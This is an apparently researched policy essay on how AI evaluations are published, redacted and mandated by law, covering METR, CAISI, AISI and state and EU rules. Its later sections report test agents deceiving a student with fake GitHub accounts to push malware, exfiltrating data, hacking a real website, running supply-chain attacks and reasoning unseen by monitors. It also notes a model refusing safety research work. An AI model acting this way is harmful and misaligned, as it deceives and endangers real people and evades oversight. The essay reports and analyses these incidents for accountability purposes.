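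The simplest reading of the 80% is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. If Anthropic is moving at 2 times its old rate, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate. If AI's share were only 30%, the rate without AI would be 1.7 times the old one. The share matters because better AI can speed up the work on the next AI, so an acceleration that comes mostly from AI could continue to grow, whereas the effect of a burst of hiring would probably fade.

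METR also reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell what changed METR's understanding or whether it might change again.

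### Evidence from outside the company

Other evidence can help readers check METR's conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic had announced that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate the increase in each researcher's output. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he found under every economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

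This does not mean that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, because a researcher who sets up experiments in half the time may still have to wait for computers to run them. In October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR estimated a factor of only about 2 for the company's progress. METR gave the polls very little weight.

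Two weeks after its assessment, METR published evidence that needed no redaction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests of public models and found that skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Testing public models is a useful check, but they lag behind those a company uses internally. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that there was one sudden jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

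Anthropic also wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing, published the same week as METR's assessment, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### What a redaction statement can do

METR's redaction statement for the November assessment is unusually informative. METR says that most of the best evidence is missing and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

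Readers can roughly infer which way the missing evidence points, because METR saw it and concluded that research was accelerating. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Someone else could have read the same 100 pages and reached a different conclusion.

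METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Its statement also has gaps, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, and because Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

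This is a good reason to withhold methods, but a much weaker one for the wording of the August report. Knowing that Anthropic's research is going 1.97 times as fast, rather than something below 2, would not show a rival how to match it. If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic let METR publish that figure in November, so the company can hardly have thought it very dangerous.

### Making redactions easier to trust

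A second reader with access to the full text would reduce the public's dependence on one evaluator. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI causes most of the acceleration, and that a competent evaluator with full access would answer this question correctly 80% of the time. If one evaluator answers yes, your estimate should rise to 63%. If another agrees, it should rise to 87%, and if the other disagrees, it should fall back to 30%. With $p$ for your initial estimate, $a$ for an evaluator's accuracy and $k$ for the number of evaluators who all answer yes, the result is

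$$\frac{p\,a^k}{p\,a^k + (1-p)(1-a)^k}$$

The formula assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. A second evaluator that relied on the same two people could easily repeat METR's mistakes, so it should choose some of its own data and interview other staff.

A second reader could also take on the much smaller task of comparing the full text with the public one. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 report, and a rival evaluator, a government institute or a reviewer that Anthropic's trust appoints could do it for METR's. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress subpoenas the full report.

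Companies could also replace exact figures with ranges and describe sensitive facts less precisely. METR's list of the data it saw suggests how much information this might keep from being redacted.

| Data METR saw | What a rival could learn | A less revealing form |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of unreleased models | How strong the next products are | The trend, with substitute names for the models (METR published this) |
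| Training compute in each area | Where Anthropic spends its computing power | Whether growth in compute explains the acceleration (METR published this) |
| History of efficiency improvements | Which kinds of research pay off | Whether the improvements are speeding up, steady or slowing |
| Surveys of AI's benefits by team | Which work is easiest to automate | An average for the whole company |
| Progress credited to particular staff | Whom to hire | The share due to hiring, as a range |

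The company should choose its ranges before it knows the result. If it may report either "1.5 to 2" or "2 to 3", it will put a private estimate of 1.97 in the lower range and mislead readers in the same way as in August. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 would have been more honest, because Anthropic did not know whether the true value was above or below 2.

A training method stops being much of a secret once most competitors use it, so redacted trade secrets could also be released after a preset period such as 12 months, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for biological vulnerabilities. By then, readers would know whether METR was right that no bottleneck would stop progress in that period, and could see whether it had good evidence or was lucky. But delayed release mainly helps readers judge evaluators, because it comes too late for anyone deciding what to do about the acceleration now.

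The easiest improvement would be to give a written reason for every redaction. Anthropic gave one general description for all its redactions in November, so readers can't tell whether it fits each of them. The description suits a training method but would be a poor fit for a finding about staff morale. The company could instead choose a reason for each redaction from a short list, and the evaluator could add how important the material was and whether it agreed with the redaction. This would work even for the redactions that METR found hard to describe. An entry such as "training method; trade secret; important to the conclusion; METR agrees" would not help a competitor.

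## Publishing without the developer's consent

An evaluator that gets nothing from a developer owes it no confidentiality, so the developer has nothing to redact. Once a model is public, an evaluator can work this way by opening an ordinary account and questioning the model. If the developer has released the weights, the evaluator can also download them and run the model on its own computers.

When an evaluator tests a model through an account with the developer, the developer sets the terms of service and can record the questions, change the model halfway through the test, or close the account. The developer can do none of this when the evaluator runs a downloaded copy. The evaluator can also retrain that copy to remove its safeguards, and other researchers can download the same version and repeat the test.

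| What the evaluator wants to examine | Account with a public model | Downloaded weights | Developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product as the public uses it | Yes | The model only, without the developer's own filters | Yes |
| The model without its safeguards | Only by breaking them | Yes, after retraining | If the developer agrees |
| Unreleased models | No | No | If the developer agrees |
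| Records of training, monitoring and incidents | No | No | If the developer agrees |

METR has published reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models that it labels "No company involvement". *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) states that METR has no affiliation with DeepSeek and tested a copy hosted by a third party. On METR's general autonomy tasks, R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and roughly as well as the best models of September 2024. METR found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

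METR did not have to ask DeepSeek before publishing its evaluation of R1, but DeepSeek also gave it no assurances and did not tell it whether anything in R1's training might have made the model's scores misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5 later that year, it had OpenAI's answers to its assurance checklist. It also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. R1 had been public for six weeks when METR's report came out, so if METR had found something dangerous, it would have been too late to stop people from downloading the model.

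### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI (2026) ran V4 on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. Readers might suspect an American agency of setting up a Chinese model badly, so CAISI first repeated one of DeepSeek's own published tests and got the same result.

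DeepSeek's figures showed V4 performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference came from tests DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did worst.

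CAISI combined the tests with a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's own results had suggested almost no gap between V4 and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek chose what went into its technical report, but it had no say over CAISI's.

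Outside evaluators can also publish soon after a model's release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

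Businesses thus had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. Working quickly made the evaluation less thorough, because K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

### Whom a government chooses to name

The models CAISI has evaluated by name include DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking (2025), and V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 (2026), all of which are Chinese. This is partly because CAISI can download these models without negotiating with anyone. But American companies release weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and anyone can pay to use GPT-5.5. CAISI even published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name in its V4 report, but only for comparison with the Chinese model.

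The national interest explains the pattern better. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their shortcomings might threaten national security. The V4 report also compared what models cost per task, which is useful to customers but has little to do with safety.

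A proposal in Just Security would make more use of such results. The US government and American developers would together write testing standards that a model from any country could pass or fail. According to the proposal, on present evidence no Chinese model would come close to passing. NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but buyers and other agencies could rely on them. Critics have good reason to ask who chooses the tests, because American companies would be helping to write standards that their Chinese competitors are expected to fail.

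Safety is also a sound reason to concentrate on open-weight models. If CAISI finds a flaw in a closed model, it can tell the developer, who can fix it for every user. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so people who might use the model, or be attacked with it, need to know about the flaw. The comparison with American models can even make K3 look less dangerous than it is, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, which ordinary users cannot do, but tested K3 with its safeguards on. The safety argument justifies publishing the reports on Chinese models, but it applies equally to American open-weight models.

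CAISI does publish results that help the companies it criticises. It found V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. This fits AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 and V4 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them, though the two institutes work closely together, so this is not a fully independent check. Still, CAISI's choice of models looks much more political than its measurements do. It could answer most of the criticism by publishing the same kind of report, with the same tests, on the next American open-weight model.

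### Named results from a body that depends on access

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it has more to lose by publishing without consent than CAISI, which can download V4. AISI left companies' names out of its 2024 results and its 2025 trends report, but it has also published findings about named models. It and its American counterpart reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later.

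The named reports became more detailed in 2026. In April, AISI wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated network attack later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack.

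Developers can accept results like these because a high score on a dangerous task also shows customers that the product is capable. They have less reason to welcome findings about a model's conduct, which can make the product look worse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety research.

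AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra contrasted even more with the developer's message. OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and its own evidence gave this some support. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra's behaviour drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated work tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

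AISI looked at a narrower and more dangerous behaviour, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations, without authorisation, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Transformer reported that AISI also found Astra could solve, without writing down any reasoning, maths problems that take an expert about half an hour. This ability makes a model harder to monitor. Astra may well behave better than Sol in most office work and worse in a hacking exercise, and readers can see this only because two organisations published results about the same named model.

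OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI's report on the supply-chain attacks. Companies deciding whether to adopt Astra at launch could not have read that report. AISI does not seem to have lost access by naming models. It published GPT-5.5's cyber results in the spring, and OpenAI still let it test Astra before release.

AISI's published policy allows restrictions on proprietary and sensitive information but does not specify how much influence a developer has over the text. The best evidence on this comes from August 2026, when AISI disclosed that agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had acted against real people during a test. According to OpenAI, AISI told it about the incident on 3 August. AISI published its account the next day, which gave OpenAI time to correct a mistake and prepare a reply, but hardly enough to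 negotiate the wording at length. AISI's post does not mention whether either company saw a draft. METR tells readers when a company has reviewed or approved its text, and AISI could do the same in one sentence.

### When the evaluator has to report on itself

The August disclosure covered AISI's own failure as well as the models' behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' unauthorised actions on the internet began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later.

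AISI admitted several mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though AISI pointed out that agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

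An institute in this position has a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own part in the incident. The exercise was comparing two simulated networks, and ordinary security monitoring caught the agents only after they had contacted real people, but AISI wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The press did not always emphasise AISI's part either. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, described the mistakes in the set-up, but under a subheading that said the companies' models "went rogue".

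AISI's figures are detailed enough for readers to compare the two models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Sol's one run with unauthorised actions also involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. One early transgression may therefore have led to several of the later ones, so 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take unauthorised actions from a fresh start.

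AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and that the two were still settling the scope. This puts AISI in the position developers usually occupy, with another organisation writing about its failings. It could agree in advance that METR will publish its conclusions without AISI's approval, which is what evaluators ask of developers. Anthropic also planned its own assessment of the transcripts. AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on 23 October.

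### Independent researchers and the risk of a ban

AISI and METR have agreements with the companies whose closed models they test most closely, but a university researcher with an ordinary account usually has none. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) explains that leading companies' terms of service forbid much of this testing. Researchers may not, for example, break the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to find out whether the models could threaten national security. A company can respond by suspending the account or threatening legal action. Publishing increases the risk, because a paper that describes the attack is evidence, under the researchers' own names, that they broke the terms.

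People who look for flaws in ordinary software have more protection. Companies often promise not to take legal action against them if they act in good faith, and the US Department of Justice also has safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a similar "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith safety research. The safe harbour would let researchers publish what they can already find, but it would not give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

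Companies have adopted only parts of this. At the White House in July 2023, several had already pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Some pay researchers who find security flaws, such as a way to steal data, but few do much to encourage research on safety, such as whether a chatbot will help someone make malware. In March 2024, Stanford HAI's team reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The team repeated its finding in a February 2025 brief, but some of the seven may have improved their terms since. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published later that year, some researchers can publish noncommercial work on released models without asking, but the terms protect only those who signed the contracts.

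Promises from companies would also not close gaps in the law. At an October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections address security testing. He wanted them to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs, so that people who run them do not face undue liability.

A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that software testers have rules about whom to notify and when. With AI models, his own process was to write a paper and post it online. A flaw in one company's model can also affect every business that has built a product on that model, and a researcher has no list of those businesses.

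Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the system software companies use for security holes. It includes more detailed documentation of each model, automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes over them. Its scope would also change as people find new uses for a model. The dispute process matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a developer and a researcher can disagree in good faith about whether a biased answer is a flaw, whereas a stolen password is plainly a security failure. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such methods could apply to AI safeguards.

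In software security, the company usually gets advance notice and some time to make repairs, and the researcher then publishes. This is close to a right of review, and it addresses the main legitimate reason for delay. Until more AI developers accept a similar arrangement, researchers have a reason to prefer open-weight models, because the developers cannot cut off their access. The public may then hear more about the flaws of open-weight models than about those of widely used closed ones.

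### People whom the model reached

Some findings concern people who never agreed to any test. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed malware hidden in a proposed change to a free network-scanning program. He posted a warning on GitHub, and two accounts insisted that he was wrong. Both belonged to the agent that AISI was testing, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which drew on a Reuters interview. Demir told Reuters that he thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He began to doubt himself, then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The program's maintainer rejected the change.

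The evaluator should contact people in this position before publishing, because they may still have a malicious file on their computer or trust an account that an AI agent created. AISI told GitHub before publishing, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users the agents had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties.

The need can be even more urgent when a model has broken into a real system. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI. According to OpenAI, the testing company Irregular had invented a target for a hacking exercise, but its name happened to match a real website's. Irregular had also connected the test to the internet by mistake, so an OpenAI model broke into the real site and used login details it found.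 Until the owner fixed the vulnerability, anyone who learned the site's name from a report could have tried the same attack.

Advance notice does not have to include a veto. If the website's owner could block the report, the public might never learn that a tester's mistake had let a model attack a real business. But the owner has a much better claim to anonymity than the developer. The developer chose to build and sell the model, and readers can tell from its name which model to worry about. The owner did not choose to be involved, and OpenAI could describe the break-in fully without naming the site. The owner's claim is weaker if the model reached customers' personal data, because the customers then need to know whose systems it entered. But the owner can tell them directly, without the evaluator naming the site in its report.

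Leaving out a name may not hide it for long. AISI's technical report called Demir "PERSON_C" and did not name the program, but Reuters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and published his name. Demir had agreed to an interview, but once the program's name was public, anyone could look up its maintainer, and SC Media printed the maintainer's username. Quotations can also identify people. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a line from the exchange that AISI and Anthropic had released, "I don't think your warning is fair". If the original page or a copy of it is still online, a search for that sentence could lead to everyone in the conversation. An evaluator can paraphrase such exchanges and ask the people involved beforehand whether they want to be named, since someone who has just stopped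 an attack may want the credit.

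## What the law requires to be published

Evaluators who want to see unreleased models or a developer's internal records have usually had to accept the developer's terms for publication. A law can instead require the developer to publish. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, although by December 2026 only the European and Californian ones had taken effect. None yet requires a developer to publish an outside evaluator's report. Illinois's law will be the first to do so, in 2028.

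### Europe's reports to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations does. Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must document their evaluation results and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but it doesn't require them to publish test results.

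The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show it another way. For each model, a signatory writes a Model Report that sets out its risk assessment and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally sends this report to the AI Office by the day the model is released.

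The Model Report must include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict evaluation contract could therefore keep the evaluator's findings from the AI Office as well as from the public, though the Commission can demand information from the developer directly.

Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Developers have a lot of discretion under both conditions, since they make the first judgement about what is necessary and what is sensitive.

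Article 78 of the Act requires officials who read the full report to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so they cannot simply publish an alarming passage. But the Commission can act on it by evaluating the model itself, requiring the developer to reduce a risk, or restricting the model's sale. The Act also set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Secrecy is easier to accept when the officials who keep it have such powers, as the American nuclear regulator does.

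### Public summaries in California and New York

The American state laws require developers to disclose more to the public and less to the regulator. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

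These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The amended text before the New York State Senate (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

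California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this duty.

The law requires the developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer could write that two outside teams tested the model for three weeks, without naming the teams or printing their reports. If it commissioned the tests as part of the risk assessment in its framework, it should summarise the results too. If it commissioned them separately, the law appears to require only the summary of the evaluators' involvement.

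Both states let developers redact what they publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Preventing damage to reputation is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than the terms of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But they apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, not to a voluntary report like METR's.

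The rule on explaining redactions also has a large gap, because the law requires only summaries. Suppose a developer's 100-page risk assessment contains an awkward result. If the developer published the whole document with that result blacked out, it would have to explain why. But it can publish a two-page summary that never mentions the result, and it doesn't have to explain the omission because it hasn't redacted anything.

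A separate rule partly closes this gap by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A summary that reported only the reassuring results could break this rule. But a state official would first have to find out about the omitted results, and neither law automatically sends officials the full risk assessment.

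A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. The duty to publish begins when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending it to an outside team for evaluation does not count. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, by default every three months. The company's public framework describes how it intends to manage the risk from AI agents working inside the company, but the public cannot read the results of its assessments.

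Incident reports are confidential too. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York allows 72 hours and has a similar exemption. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In New York, if a model breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody and does modest damage, its developer must report the incident only if the model also deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test meant to provoke it and must have materially increased catastrophic risk.

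From 2028, New York officials will also write an annual report for the governor and legislators that combines and anonymises information about incidents. Because the laws cover few companies, readers may still be able to guess which ones were involved.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Most of its other rules follow those of California and New York. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

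The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report, which the lead auditor must sign, also lists the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

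The Act's audit rule is much stronger than anything in the voluntary contracts, because the developer commits to publication before it knows the result and cannot withdraw. Because everyone will know that an audit is due each year, a missing report will also count against the developer in a way that a secret pre-release test does not. However, the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The audit checks whether the developer follows the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing whether each model can help with cyberattacks, but sets a very high threshold for concern. If the developer runs the tests and the model scores below the threshold, the auditor can report substantial compliance. The Act calls for the auditor's recommendations on how to comply better, but not for its opinion of the threshold.

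Illinois officials have less access than those at the EU's AI Office. The developer sends them only a redacted copy of the audit report and can keep the redactions even if they ask for access. Another clause exempts any unredacted version the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

The law gives the auditor no explicit right to comment on what the developer cuts from the audit report, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. Anthropic's contract gives METR more in this respect. But the next year's auditor can see the previous report unredacted, and must check whether the developer followed the redaction rules. If that auditor finds that the developer removed a passage without proper grounds, it should say so in its own report.

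Developers can also require auditors to read documents on the premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend its conclusion if the developer later disputes it.

Opponents in Illinois focused on who would do the auditing. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in an early draft that would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then tightened the requirements, and the Act now says auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. The industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about compliance. That worry is reasonable for a phrase like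 "substantially complied", although the requirement to explain each material deviation gives readers something firmer to assess.

The pool of suitable auditors may be small. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. The Act also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not define "financial interest". A court might read it to mean only shares, or to include valuable business between the two firms. Faculty would be a difficult case because its parent company, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

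Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.005% of revenue, or $1 million, compared with a maximum of $600 million under EU law. A developer that expected a bad audit to cost it tens of millions in lost business might prefer to pay the Illinois penalty, although it would still have to explain the attorney general's lawsuit to customers.

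### Voluntary schemes and federal rules

California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models, but does not require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework in which a state agency will ensure that these organisations have the right expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reported that Newsom at the same time signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

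These laws should make it easier to tell a serious auditor from a poor one, but a developer that expects a bad assessment can still decline to commission one.

The federal government has also relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and an external auditor in the White House Accord, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the public has no legal right to see what an auditor finds under it.

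Federal rules could still change what Illinois residents get to read. The Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as substantially equivalent. The federal text must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, which a voluntary accord does not appear to do. The Act does not list publication of the audit report as a separate condition, but Illinois could require it as part of an equivalent audit. The state would be wise to settle this before a developer asks.

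### The binding laws compared

| Law | Who must publish | What they must publish | What they may remove | Who sees the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Trade secrets and confidential business information | AI Office, on request for the technical documentation |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Summary of the Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | AI Office |
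| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Large developers | Framework; summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Nobody outside the company automatically |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | As in California | As in California | Nobody outside the company automatically |
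| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | As in California | The auditor; officials get the redacted copy |

### Private access and public conclusions

Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious audit than the one Illinois will require. In their view, publishing more documents cannot by itself create justified trust, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would therefore give auditors deep access to a company's secrets and publish the auditors' conclusions.

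The paper borrows methods from company takeovers to make companies willing to give auditors access. A buyer often needs to see a rival's secrets before setting a price, so a "clean team" reads them in isolation and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors could similarly work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Software can sometimes protect both sides by letting an auditor run private tests on a private model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

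The public needs to know how much to rely on a conclusion it cannot check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests the model, reads company documents and largely trusts what the company says | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
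| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests, samples its logs and interviews staff | Long-running concealment; problems in areas it did not sample |
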